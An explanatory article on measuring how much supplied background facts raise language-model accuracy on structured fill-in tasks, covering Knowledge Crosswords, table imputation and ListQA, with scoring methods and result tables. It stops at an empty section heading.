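# Background knowledge in the prompt and language-model accuracy on structured fill-in tasks

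## Structured fill-in tasks and how the value of supplied facts is measured

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. Models can answer many factual questions from training alone. This knowledge is called parametric, after the parameters (numerical weights) that training adjusts. Developers also put relevant facts in the prompt, often after an automatic search of a document collection, and expect this to improve accuracy.

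Structured fill-in tasks are one way to measure how much a model's accuracy rises when the prompt includes the relevant facts, and how that rise changes as the problems get harder. In such a task, the model receives an incomplete structure, such as a sentence, a network of facts, a table or a list, and must fill in the blanks so that every condition in the problem holds.

### Four examples

The smallest structured fill-in task is a cloze sentence, which has a word removed. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used cloze sentences to test which facts language models of the time had learned in training. They wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), turned it into "Dante was born in ___", and counted the fact as known if the model predicted the right word. They regarded the result as a lower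 bound on what the model knew, since a model may miss a fact under one wording and produce it under another.

Several triples that share blanks make a network. *Knowledge Crosswords* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,101 such problems built from YAGO, a public database of general facts. In one of them, blank 2 has to satisfy two constraints, (blank 2, is married to, Dick Powell) and (blank 2, acted in, Support Your Local Gunfighter). The options are Suzanne Pleshette, Joan Blondell and James Garner. All three acted in the film, but only Blondell also married Powell.

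Tables with an empty cell are the most practical case, because spreadsheets are full of them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Fill*, give three real examples that need quite different things from a model:

- In a table of Super Bowl games the winner for 2014 is missing. The model has to know that the Seattle Seahawks won, and write the entry in the format of the rest of the column.
- In a table of team rankings every column contains 1, 2 and 3 once each and "NR" everywhere else. One column lacks its 3, so the empty cell must be 3.
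- In a table of county election results Bill Clinton's share is missing, and the other shares are 36.05%, 28.66% and 1.10%. The answer is what remains of 100%, or 34.19%.

The last example is a list with required attributes. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asks for the awards that nominated *John Wick: Chapter 4* for best stunts in 2023 and 2024, with the recipient and result of each. The reference answer has four entries. A model that recalls the St. Louis film critics' award must also recall its recipients, Scott Rogers and Stephen Dunlevy, and that they were runners-up.

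All of these tasks require the model to have the relevant facts and fit them together, but in very different proportions. Filling in Dante's birthplace requires little more than the fact itself, and filling in Clinton's vote share requires little more than arithmetic. The network and the list require a good deal of both.

Results on tables give a rough idea of how much the mixture matters. Liu and colleagues tested models on 200 tables from each of eleven sources, allowed them to decline to answer, and recorded the share of all cells that a model filled correctly while keeping at least 90% of its entries right. OpenAI's o3-pro reached 100% on tables where arithmetic within the row gives the missing value, and 43% on Wikipedia tables, which more often call for outside knowledge. The measure also depends on how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones,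 so it does not test knowledge alone. On tables from business software, o3-pro scored 2% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 66%.

*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports that models filled gaps well in public datasets and less well in private or specialised ones, and attributes the difference to background knowledge from training. A high score on a public table may therefore depend heavily on facts the model already had.

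### Partial credit and full credit

Researchers score a problem with several blanks in two ways, and Ding and colleagues report both:

partial credit = number of blanks filled correctly / number of blanks in the problem

full credit = 1 if every blank is correct, otherwise 0

Another problem shows the difference between partial and full credit. One blank is a film that Jada Pinkett Smith directed and Paz Vega acted in. The other is an actor who appeared in both that film and *Prom Night*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly named the film, *The Human Contract*, but for the actor it chose Johnathon Schaech, who was in *Prom Night* but not *The Human Contract*, instead of Idris Elba, who was in both. With one of two blanks correct, the response scores one half for partial credit and zero for full credit.

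The measured value of supplied facts depends on the scoring method. Suppose that facts raise a model's accuracy on each blank from 60% to 90%, and that errors on different blanks are independent. Partial credit rises by 30 points however many blanks there are, but full credit on a problem with three blanks rises by about 51 points, from 22% to 73%. Comparisons between problems with different numbers of blanks have to allow for this.

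Lists need a slightly different score because the model can also give too many entries or too few. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair each entry with the closest one in the reference answer, have a second model judge each pair, and compute F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of given entries that are right) and recall (the share of reference entries that the model found).

### What goes into the prompt

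Experiments on supplied facts compare up to four conditions. In the no-facts condition, often called closed-book, the model sees only the problem, so its score reflects the knowledge stored in its parameters plus whatever it can infer or guess.

Noisy facts are the right facts mixed with irrelevant ones. Ding and colleagues put four triples in the prompt for each constraint, one containing the correct answer and three irrelevant, and shuffle them all. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) tests a version of this in which the model gets a complete long text that contains the useful passages.

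Retrieved facts come from a search program, which may not find the right ones. Xia's main setup matches words in the question against chunks of the text and gives the model the best three. For tables, the survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) describes systems that search a large store of other tables for similar rows, rerank the candidates, and show the model the best ones beside the incomplete row. These systems depend heavily on what the store contains. Liu and colleagues ran one of them, LakeFill, on their eleven sources with a store made up of the test tables. At the 90% standard, it filled 83% of cells in the one source where one column determines another, as a product number determines a product name, and none in the other ten.

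Oracle facts are the right facts with nothing irrelevant added. Xia supplies only the passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer. Ding and colleagues go further and give the model the problem's constraints with the correct answers filled in, so it has little to do except copy them. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also use the word "oracle", but they supply the whole Wikipedia page from which annotators wrote the question. That page usually contains much that the question does not need, so their condition is closer to noisy facts.

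### Gain and recovered share

Accuracy with facts in the prompt is not enough to tell where a model's answers came from. Xia points out that a model may answer correctly from parametric knowledge without using the supplied text, or answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the right passage. In Xia's example, two systems both score 60% with facts, but without them one scores 10% and the other 50%. The facts therefore raised the first system's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the second's by 10.

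The difference is the gain, in percentage points:

gain = score with facts − score without facts

The gain has a blind spot of its own. Two systems may both gain 30 points when perfect facts would have brought one of them 40 points and the other 80. Xia therefore divides the gain by the gain from oracle facts, which gives the recovered share:

recovered share = (score with facts − score without facts) / (score with oracle facts − score without facts)

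The table shows both of Xia's pairs. Systems A and B are the first pair, each with an assumed oracle score of 90%. Systems C and D are the second pair, with baselines chosen to fit the stated gains.

| System | No facts | With facts | Oracle facts | Gain | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 90% | 50 points | 62.5% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 90% | 10 points | 25% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 70% | 30 points | 75% |
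| D | 10% | 40% | 90% | 30 points | 37.5% |

System B gained 10 of a possible 40 points. Such a low recovered share suggests that the facts were missing from the prompt or hard to find in it, since the same model does much better when it sees only the right facts. The ratio is meaningful only if oracle facts raise the score, and all three scores must come from the same model on the same problems under the same scoring rule.

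### Four outcomes for a single problem

Averages conceal what happens to individual problems. Ding and colleagues sort each problem by whether the model solved it with facts and whether it solved it without, which gives four groups:

- Right in both conditions. The model probably had the facts already and could combine them, or it guessed well among the options.
- Right only with facts. The model most likely lacked a fact and could use it once it was there.
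- Right only without facts. The supplied text seems to have done harm.
- Wrong in both. If the right facts really were in the prompt, the failure points towards combining them. With noisy or retrieved facts, the model may also have overlooked the right one, or the search may never have found it.

The gain depends on only two of these groups. It equals the share of problems that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for hypothetical variations on a case, but it holds for any text added to a prompt. System B's 10-point gain could mean that the facts corrected 10% of the problems and spoiled none, or that they corrected 50% and spoiled 40%. The two averages alone cannot rule out either possibility.

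Added context does sometimes spoil a correct answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered eight questions correctly with no context but failed them when given cleanly retrieved passages. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San Francisco 49ers without context and "Not enough information" with it. The search had missed the relevant passage, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. These eight failures therefore reflect the instruction more than any gap in knowledge or reasoning.

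Some movement between the groups reflects only instability. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words in front of ordinary test questions. Average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. Accuracy on individual questions moved much more, in both directions, and the average shift per question was 13.6 points for the least stable combination of model and test. They sampled 20 answers per question in each condition and subtracted the shift expected from chance alone, which they estimated by comparing random draws from the no-context answers with one another.

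If an experiment asks each question only once per condition, some problems will fall into "right only with facts" or "right only without" for reasons unrelated to the facts. Asking each question several times solves part of this problem. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a model judged whether research ideas were new, and retrieval turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones. The closer analysis included only ideas that the model judged correctly in all three attempts without retrieval and wrongly in all three with it. That filter removes much of the random variation between attempts, but it cannot separate the effect of the retrieved content from the effect of a longer prompt. A control with irrelevant text of equal length would separate them.

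### Distractors in the options and distractors in the facts

Problems get harder when they contain hard negative distractors, which are wrong options or unhelpful passages chosen because they closely resemble the right one. Distractors can appear among the answer options or the supplied facts, and the Dick Powell problem has both kinds. Pleshette and Garner are distractors among the options, since each acted in the film but neither married Powell. A distractor among the supplied facts is called a confounding fact. Here it is the triple (June Allyson, is married to, Dick Powell), which is true and matches one of the constraints but does not help, because Allyson does not fit the whole network.

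Ding and colleagues use three rules to set the difficulty of their wrong options. The loosest requires only that the option can play the same role in the relation, so the wrong options for an actor are other actors. A stricter rule adds that the option must come from the same neighbourhood of the database. For hard problems, the option must also satisfy at least one constraint whose other end is already known, so a model that checks only that constraint cannot exclude it.

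Difficult wrong options can lower accuracy even when the prompt supplies no text. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a closed-book test with harder wrong options, IBM's Granite-3.1-8B correctly answered 58.7% of questions about what a drug treats and 12.8% of questions about when patients should not take it.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) distinguish three grades of unhelpful supplied text. Easy passages repeat a filler sentence about green grass and blue sky, and random passages come from arbitrary Wikipedia articles. Hard passages are on the question's topic but do not contain the answer, and Gao and colleagues checked this with a second model.

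A distractor's effect on the gain depends on whether it is in the answer options or the supplied facts. Tempting options are present in every condition, so they can lower the closed-book score (without facts), the score with facts and the oracle score, and the gain may rise or fall. Confounding facts appear only in the condition that includes them, so they don't affect the closed-book or oracle scores. Any drop they cause in the score with facts lowers the gain by the same amount and also reduces the recovered share.

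### Two readings of the evidence

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that models fail mostly because they lack facts, and that combining facts remains a difficulty mainly for smaller models. Ding and colleagues agree about easy and medium problems, but they attribute failures on hard ones to reasoning over the network, because the model they tested still failed many of those problems with the facts in the prompt. If Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran are right, most problems that a model fails without facts should become solvable with them, whatever their difficulty. If Ding and colleagues are right, the group of problems that a model fails both with and without facts should grow as the problems get harder, even when the supplied facts are clean.

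## The Knowledge Crosswords experiment

Ding and colleagues released *Knowledge Crosswords* in October 2023 and published it in August 2024 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. At each of three difficulty levels, they tested models with no facts, with a noisy passage and with oracle facts. Nearly all of their scores come from GPT-3.5, with a few from GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the scores don't describe current models.

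Most earlier tests of what models know asked for one fact, or for a chain of facts in which every step has a single answer. In a network of facts, several candidates can satisfy one constraint, and other constraints may then rule some of them out. Ding and colleagues call reasoning over such networks geometric knowledge reasoning. They expected language models to struggle with it because models write from left to right, while a solver may have to try a candidate, find that it breaks another constraint, and go back.

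### Building the problems

Ding and colleagues made the networks in five steps:

1. They filtered YAGO. They dropped facts about places (where someone was born, lived or died), facts that change over time, such as a person's employer, and relations that are not self-evident, such as "influences" or "is known for". Seventeen relations remained, among them "acted in", "is married to", "has won prize" and "has gender".
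2. They picked a random starting entity with 5, 7 or 9 links and collected the entities up to five links away from it. They kept at most eight entities at each distance, which made the networks long rather than dense.
3. They removed entities one at a time, at random from among the better connected ones, until the largest connected piece was down to a set size of between 6 and 11 entities. Entities with very many links, they reasoned, tend to make a problem ambiguous.
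4. They blanked out between a quarter and a half of the remaining entities, choosing those with the most links inside the piece so that each blank had several constraints on it.
5. They searched the filtered YAGO for every combination of entities that satisfies all the constraints, and kept a network only if there was exactly one.

This left 873 networks. YAGO is incomplete, so a second valid answer could still exist in the real world, though Ding and colleagues think this is rare. They kept the constraints as triples because rewriting them as sentences can introduce errors.

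Each network could then yield an easy, a medium and a hard problem with the same constraints and answers. Only the wrong options differ. They follow the three rules described earlier, from the loosest for easy problems to the strictest for hard ones. The neighbourhood in the two stricter rules is the set of entities from step 2.

The result was 869 easy, 873 medium and 359 hard problems. The hard set has fewer problems, presumably because many blanks do not have enough near misses in YAGO. Hard problems average 7.1 entities and 2.6 blanks, slightly fewer than the 7.3 and 2.9 in the other two sets, so their extra difficulty must come mainly from the options.

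### A worked problem

The full Dick Powell problem has two blanks and six constraints. The options for blank 1 are female and male, and those for blank 2 are Pleshette, Blondell and Garner.

In the noisy condition the prompt also contains 24 triples, four for each constraint. The table sorts them by constraint.

| Constraint | Supplied triple with the answer | The other three supplied triples |
|---|---|---|
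| (blank 2, is married to, Dick Powell) | Joan Blondell, married to Powell | June Allyson, married to Powell; Bradley Cooper, to Jennifer Esposito; Charlie Chaplin, to Oona O'Neill |
| (blank 2, acted in, Support Your Local Gunfighter) | Joan Blondell, in the film | Suzanne Pleshette, James Garner and Jack Elam, all in the film |
| (Dick Powell, is married to, blank 2) | Powell, married to Joan Blondell | Powell, married to June Allyson; the Cooper and Chaplin marriages again |
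| (Dick Powell, has gender, blank 1) | Powell, male | Eric Maskin, Charlie Chaplin and Robert Bly, all male |
| (Borislav Mikhailov, has gender, blank 1) | Mikhailov, male | Maskin, Bly and Chaplin again |
| (Cole Tinkler, has gender, blank 1) | Tinkler, male | Chaplin, Maskin and Bly again |

Blank 1 takes one step. The passage has a triple stating that Powell is male, and the triples for Mikhailov and Tinkler agree.

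Blank 2 takes another step, because the passage lists all three options as members of the film's cast. The passage names two wives of Powell, and only Blondell is among the options, so the answer is male and Joan Blondell. A model that used only the film constraint would have a one-in-three chance of getting blank 2 right.

All 24 triples are true. Ding and colleagues call the 18 extra ones confounding and gave priority to triples that meet all three of their rules for wrong options. In this problem, however, only five of the 18 are near misses: Allyson's marriage, listed twice, and the three other cast members. The other 13 concern people with no connection to the question. The printed prompt also shuffles triples only within each constraint's group of four, which makes the right triple easier to find than in a fully mixed list.

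The oracle version, which Ding and colleagues call the upper bound, removes all 18 extra triples and leaves only the six constraints, with "Joan Blondell" and "male" filled in.

### Scores for GPT-3.5

The table gives GPT-3.5's full credit, with partial credit in brackets. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples. The random baseline picks an option for each blank by chance.

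| Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.1% (34.3%) | 5.5% (34.2%) | 8.4% (33.5%) |
| No facts | 57.1% (81.3%) | 60.6% (83.3%) | 24.8% (57.2%) |
| Noisy passage | 93.7% (97.3%) | 94.2% (97.4%) | 55.4% (77.9%) |
| Oracle facts | 96.7% (98.8%) | 97.4% (99.1%) | 82.2% (91.8%) |

Random guessing gets about a third of the blanks right because most blanks have three options. It gets full credit slightly more often on hard problems only because they have fewer blanks.

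With the noisy passage in the prompt, GPT-3.5 came within about three points of its oracle score on easy and medium problems, but it still failed almost half the time on hard ones. Ding and colleagues averaged over seven ways of prompting, with and without the passage, and found that the full-credit score fell by 29.7 points from easy to hard problems. They point out that both levels require the same knowledge.

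That is true of the facts in the answer, but less so of the facts a model needs to pick it. If the wrong options for an actor are drawn from all of YAGO, a model can often exclude them with a vague idea of who worked with whom. If every option was in the film, the model has to know about the marriage. Part of the drop in the no-facts row may therefore come from missing knowledge that the easy options did not require.

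The scores cover only responses that finished within GPT-3.5's context limit of about 4,000 tokens. For the 359 hard problems, 341 responses finished without facts and 328 with the passage, so the two rows do not cover exactly the same problems. With 328 problems, a score near 55% has a 95% margin of error of roughly five points either way.

### Chain-of-thought and two other ways of prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write intermediate steps before its answer, and it raises accuracy on many reasoning tasks. Ding and colleagues tried it with five worked examples in the prompt, each listing the constraints with the right names filled in and then giving the answer letters. They also tried a version that sampled five responses per problem and took a vote. In a third method, least-to-most prompting, the model considers one constraint, then two, then three, and notes after each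 addition which options are still possible.

None of these methods helped much. Knowledge Crosswords says this is because they keep the model moving from left to right and never get it to check a guess and withdraw it if it's wrong. The paper introduces two methods that force the model to do this.

In Staged Prompting the model fills one blank at a time and keeps a running record of the blanks it has filled and the constraints still open. Each stage has three steps:

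1. The model picks an open constraint and proposes an option for one blank in it.
2. It writes that option into every constraint that contains the blank.
3. It checks whether any completed constraint is false. If one is, it goes back and proposes something else. If none is, it moves on to the next blank.

On the Dick Powell problem, GPT-3.5 began with Powell's gender, chose male, and completed the three gender constraints. It then took the marriage constraint, chose Blondell, and completed the other three. Both checks passed, and the answer was right.

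GPT-3.5 used the same method on the problem about *The Human Contract*, where it chose Johnathon Schaech over Idris Elba because Schaech was in *Prom Night*. It then wrote that Schaech had also acted in *The Human Contract*, which is false, and the passage contained no such triple. In the check that immediately followed, GPT-3.5 reported no error.

Verify-All is simpler. The model proposes options for all the blanks at once, writes out every constraint with those options filled in, and checks for errors. If it finds one, it proposes a new set. On the Dick Powell problem, GPT-3.5 first proposed the gender female and Joan Blondell, detected the error in Powell's gender, and then gave the right answer. The check failed on a problem about the film *The Private Eyes*. GPT-3.5 proposed the actor Don Knotts and the gender female, wrote that Knotts was female, and detected no error. The right answer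 was the actress Grace Zabriskie.

The next table gives GPT-3.5's full credit under all seven prompts. Medium problems followed nearly the same pattern as easy ones.

| Prompt | Easy, no facts | Easy, noisy passage | Hard, no facts | Hard, noisy passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.1% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 55.4% |
| Five worked examples | 60.8% | 93.2% | 25.3% | 54.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.0% | 86.5% | 27.0% | 56.3% |
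| Chain-of-thought with voting | 45.8% | 89.8% | 28.4% | 57.4% |
| Least-to-most | 47.3% | 68.9% | 19.2% | 43.5% |
| Staged Prompting | 34.3% | 81.6% | 15.8% | 44.5% |
| Verify-All | 62.3% | 96.1% | 29.8% | 64.6% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made no clear difference on hard problems, where it scored within a few points of zero-shot prompting. On easy problems it lowered scores, by 13 points when the prompt included no facts. Adding more worked examples did not fix this. In a separate test without facts, chain-of-thought prompting scored best with no examples, except on full credit for hard problems.

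Verify-All had the best score in every column, and its lead on hard problems with the passage is too large to be explained by the margin of error. Ding and colleagues found that the lead came from better first guesses, not from revising wrong ones. GPT-3.5 detected an error and proposed a new set of options in only three of the 359 hard problems with the passage. Verify-All and chain-of-thought prompting solved the same two of those three, and both failed the third. Ding and colleagues take the better first guesses as a sign that the model can consider all the constraints jointly when the prompt asks it to verify them.

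Their explanation for why chain-of-thought prompting failed is therefore rather weak. If the cause were a lack of backtracking, a method that almost never backtracks should not have fixed the problem.

The order in which the model writes its answer fits the scores on easy problems better. Zero-shot prompts, prompts with plain worked examples, and Verify-All have the model choose options straight away, and they have the three highest scores on easy problems both with and without the passage. The other four methods have the model write constraints or candidates first, so it can commit to a mistake before it chooses. This explanation is only a guess, because the pattern mostly disappears on hard problems and the study has no experiment that isolates the order.

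Two further tests suggest that GPT-3.5 seldom rejected an option after considering it. The first varied the position of the right option on hard problems without facts. Under Staged Prompting, scores fell as the right option moved down the list, as expected if the model accepts an early wrong option. Under chain-of-thought prompting, scores rose instead.

In the second test, Ding and colleagues removed the right option and told the model that it could answer "none of the above". Without facts in the prompt, GPT-3.5 earned full credit on 14.0% of easy problems and 3.1% of hard ones. When the right option was still there, the instruction reduced the share of easy problems with full credit from 60.8% to 46.8%.

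Staged Prompting did badly because GPT-3.5 lost track of the steps, even when a program handled the updating for it, whereas GPT-4 learned them from the examples. Errors in the printed prompts may also have hurt the results. The supplied facts are swapped between the first two worked examples for Staged Prompting, and one Verify-All example ends with the wrong letter.

### Problems that GPT-3.5 failed with and without facts

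Ding and colleagues sorted the problems into the four groups described earlier to find out what caused the model's errors. With the passage in the prompt, the model correctly answered most of the easy and medium problems it had failed without it, so they believe missing facts were the main obstacle on those problems.

The share of hard problems that GPT-3.5 failed in both conditions was consistently above 30% with chain-of-thought prompting and with Verify-All, and zero-shot prompting followed a similar trend. The paper takes this as evidence that the obstacle on hard problems was reasoning over the network.

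In the published scores for Verify-All, GPT-3.5 failed 70.2% of hard problems without the facts in the prompt and 35.4% with the passage. At least 34.8% of hard problems must therefore have gone from wrong to right, about as many as remained unsolved. These figures are approximate because slightly different sets of responses finished. Missing facts still accounted for a large part of the failures on hard problems, and the conclusion about reasoning applies only to the failures that remained with the passage.

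Even that part may include problems where the model overlooked the right triple in the passage. GPT-3.5's zero-shot score on hard problems rose from 55.4% to 82.2% when the prompt gave only the oracle facts, without the extra triples, but this also removed most of the need to combine facts.

The result also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4 with Staged Prompting and the same kind of passage failed only 5.8% of the hard problems, so it can't have failed more than 5.8% of them in both conditions.

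### Later uses of the benchmark

No one appears to have published a rerun of the noisy-passage or oracle condition with a newer model. Researchers still use the benchmark, but the scores they report do not show how much supplied facts affect accuracy.

Ding and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100 of the problems. It earned full credit on 5%, the same as random choice. After training on 1,471 of the 2,101 problems, it reached 17%. They chose the training problems at random, and the same network can appear at three levels with the same answers, so some of the improvement may come from remembering networks from training.

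Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, tested whether training on artificial graph puzzles, such as finding the shortest path between two points, carries over to real problems. They turned each knowledge crossword into a single question with four options and put no facts in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% before training, 50.6% after training on a mixture of the puzzles, and 82.5% after training on real knowledge crosswords. Training on the task can therefore raise accuracy substantially without facts in the prompt, but the result does not show how much of the gain came from learning facts and how much from learning the format.

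Two more studies used the benchmark to compare ways of combining several small models, all versions of Google's Gemma 7B. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, searched for better weights by moving a group of models towards the best ones found so far, and reached 42.8%. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Swarms*, searched for both better weights and the best way to pass text from one model to the next. Their system scored 45.0%, against 34.6% for the best single model. In their main comparisons, both studies report one accuracy figure for the whole benchmark, without separating problems with supplied facts from those without.

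## The view that missing facts are the main obstacle

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran of Amazon published ListQA in October 2026 and concluded from it that models "can organize facts but struggle to retrieve them from parameters alone". On this view, a model that gets a list wrong could usually have assembled it if given the entries. Longer thinking should therefore raise scores much less than supplying facts does, because it gives the model no new facts.

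### The ListQA questions and their scoring

For ListQA, 44 annotators wrote 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables. Answers have three to ten entries, with an average of 4.7. Some questions require only names, and others, like the one about *John Wick*, also require details of each entry. Annotators put dates into questions whose answers could change, and favoured the years 2017 to 2024, which training data cover less thoroughly. A second annotator checked every question, and a later audit found errors in 8 of 481.

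The score works in five steps:

1. A program splits the model's list and the reference list into entries. It ignores anything the model writes outside the list.
2. It compares every entry in one list with every entry in the other and measures how many words they share.
3. An algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap, so the order of the entries makes no difference.
4. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair correct or incorrect by its meaning. An entry left without a partner counts as incorrect.
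5. The program computes precision, recall and F1.

One question asks for the stadiums and arenas with more than 15,000 seats that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, along with each one's opening year, city, capacity, type and home teams. The reference answer has five. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 named three of them, but its entry for the Chase Center counted as wrong because it left out one of the two home teams. Its precision was 2/3, its recall 2/5 and its F1 50%. An entry with even one missing detail counts as wrong, so the scoring is fairly harsh on questions with many details.

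Human graders marked 3,313 entries by the same rules and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 92.8% of them. The human graders were slightly more generous. On the same sample, for example, they scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 37.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored it at 34.6%.

### Scores without supplied facts

Many recent models have a thinking mode, a long chain-of-thought learned in training. With thinking off and no facts in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest of 31 models, at 36.5%. Three versions of Claude Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within three points of it. Sixteen of the 31 scored below 20%, and the weakest, Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, scored 3.3%.

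Formatting explains only a little of this, at least for the stronger models. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also computed a looser score that credits each correct name or detail anywhere in the response, whatever its layout. Claude Opus 4.6 got 40.2% on it, compared with 34.6% on the main score.

Other patterns in the results suggest that missing knowledge limits accuracy. Every model did better on questions about fixed historical facts than on questions limited to a range of years. Models were weakest on Africa and Asia, which English-language training text covers less well. They typically scored only one to three points higher on questions with exactly three entries than on questions with more, so list length alone had little effect.

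Thinking raised scores by only 2.7 to 9.2 points in the eight models that ran both with and without it. Some of the gain came from interpreting the question more accurately. For example, one question asked for the Midwest Regional all-tournament team of the 2018 college basketball championship. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed four colleges and scored zero without thinking, but named four of the six players with it.

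The highest scores in the study come from two thinking models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (60.7%) and Gemini 3 Flash (56.4%). The best score among models that answer directly is 36.5%. Neither Gemini model can run with thinking off, so how much thinking contributed to their scores is unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a low thinking setting and generated less text than Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that it contains more factual knowledge.

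### Scores with the source page

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question and told them to answer only from it. The table shows F1 in each condition, and the gain from thinking for the three models included in both comparisons.

| Model | No facts | With source page | Gain from page | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 84.7% | 50.1 points | 3.3 points |
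| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0% | 83.0% | 55.0 points | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 75.8% | 48.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.4% | 70.6% | 50.2 points | not reported |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 80.5% | 64.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8% | 63.5% | 47.7 points | not reported |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13.8% | 73.3% | 59.5 points | not reported |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8% | 47.7% | 42.9 points | not reported |
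| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | 37.6% | 34.3 points | not reported |

Adding the page raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy about five times as much as thinking did, and raised that of Google's Gemma 4 31B about 24 times as much. The thinking runs were not especially long (Claude Opus 4.6 had a budget of 2,048 tokens), but longer runs would have to help a great deal to close a gap of this size.

The page also changed the ranking. Gemma 4 31B was fifth of the nine models without it and third with it, ahead of GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran take this as evidence that closed-book scores measure stored knowledge rather than reading ability. The top two and bottom two models kept their places, however, and the gaps between models are more informative than their ranks. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemma 4 31B by 18.6 points without the page and by 4.2 points with it.

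The whole gain may not come from supplying missing facts, because the page includes the table from which the annotator wrote the question, and some of the facts are already combined there. In a table of stadiums, for example, each row lists the year, city, capacity and home team, so a model only has to pick the right rows. A fairer test of whether models can combine facts would supply the same facts as separate sentences in random order, but the study has no such condition.

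### Cloze sentences with added text in 2020

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) reported an early version of this result in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*. They repeated their first cloze test of what models know, from a year earlier, with text added to the sentences. They used Google's BERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, without extra training. They counted how often its top guess was right, averaged over the relations in the test.

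| Added text | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| A passage about another subject, with a plausible wrong answer | 30.0% |
| Five sentences written by another language model | 29.0% |
| The first paragraph that a search of Wikipedia returned | 42.8% |
| An oracle snippet: up to five sentences from Wikipedia, known to be relevant | 63.6% |

The search recovered only 37% of the gain from the oracle snippet, mainly because the paragraph it found often did not contain the answer. Dates of birth are the clearest example of missing facts, since BERT got 1.4% of them right without added text and 98.1% with the oracle snippet.

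On the largest part of the test, the retrieved paragraph corrected 17.2% of BERT's answers and changed 6.3% from right to wrong. Text from the other language model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on news articles, corrected 7.0% and changed 8.2% from right to wrong. This text was often irrelevant or false, but BERT treated it as a plausible continuation of the question and so did not ignore it. BERT largely ignored the passages about other subjects, but only when a special marker separated them from the question. Without the marker, they lowered its score by 12.4 points.

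### Longer thinking and facts the model never learned

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without search, and varied how long the models thought. For most models, more thinking did not reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed.

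Wrong answers often became more common as models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points. Most of the new errors, including 95% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, were on questions that the models had declined to answer at a lower reasoning setting. On one question, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning started with the suggestion that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, went on to include made-up supporting details, and ended with 2005 described as fairly certain, though it was wrong.

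Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Let A be the correct answer to a question whose answer nobody could work out from other facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model that thinks without searching has only its own weights to draw on, so

I(A; the model's final answer) ≤ I(A; the model's weights)

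However long the reasoning, the final answer cannot contain more information about A than the weights do. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, it follows that

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; the model's weights) + log 2) / log m

If a question has 1,000 possible answers and the model's weights contain no information about which one is correct, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time. Putting the relevant fact in the prompt removes this limit on accuracy, because the model no longer has to get the answer from its weights.

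In a test of GPT-5 mini on questions that need hard-to-find information, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when the model could search. When it could not search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to facts that are absent from the weights and that the model cannot infer. It includes no estimate of how many facts are absent. Many blanks in a structured task have several constraints, so a model may be able to work out an entry it has never seen stated.

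### Facts the model has stored but cannot recall

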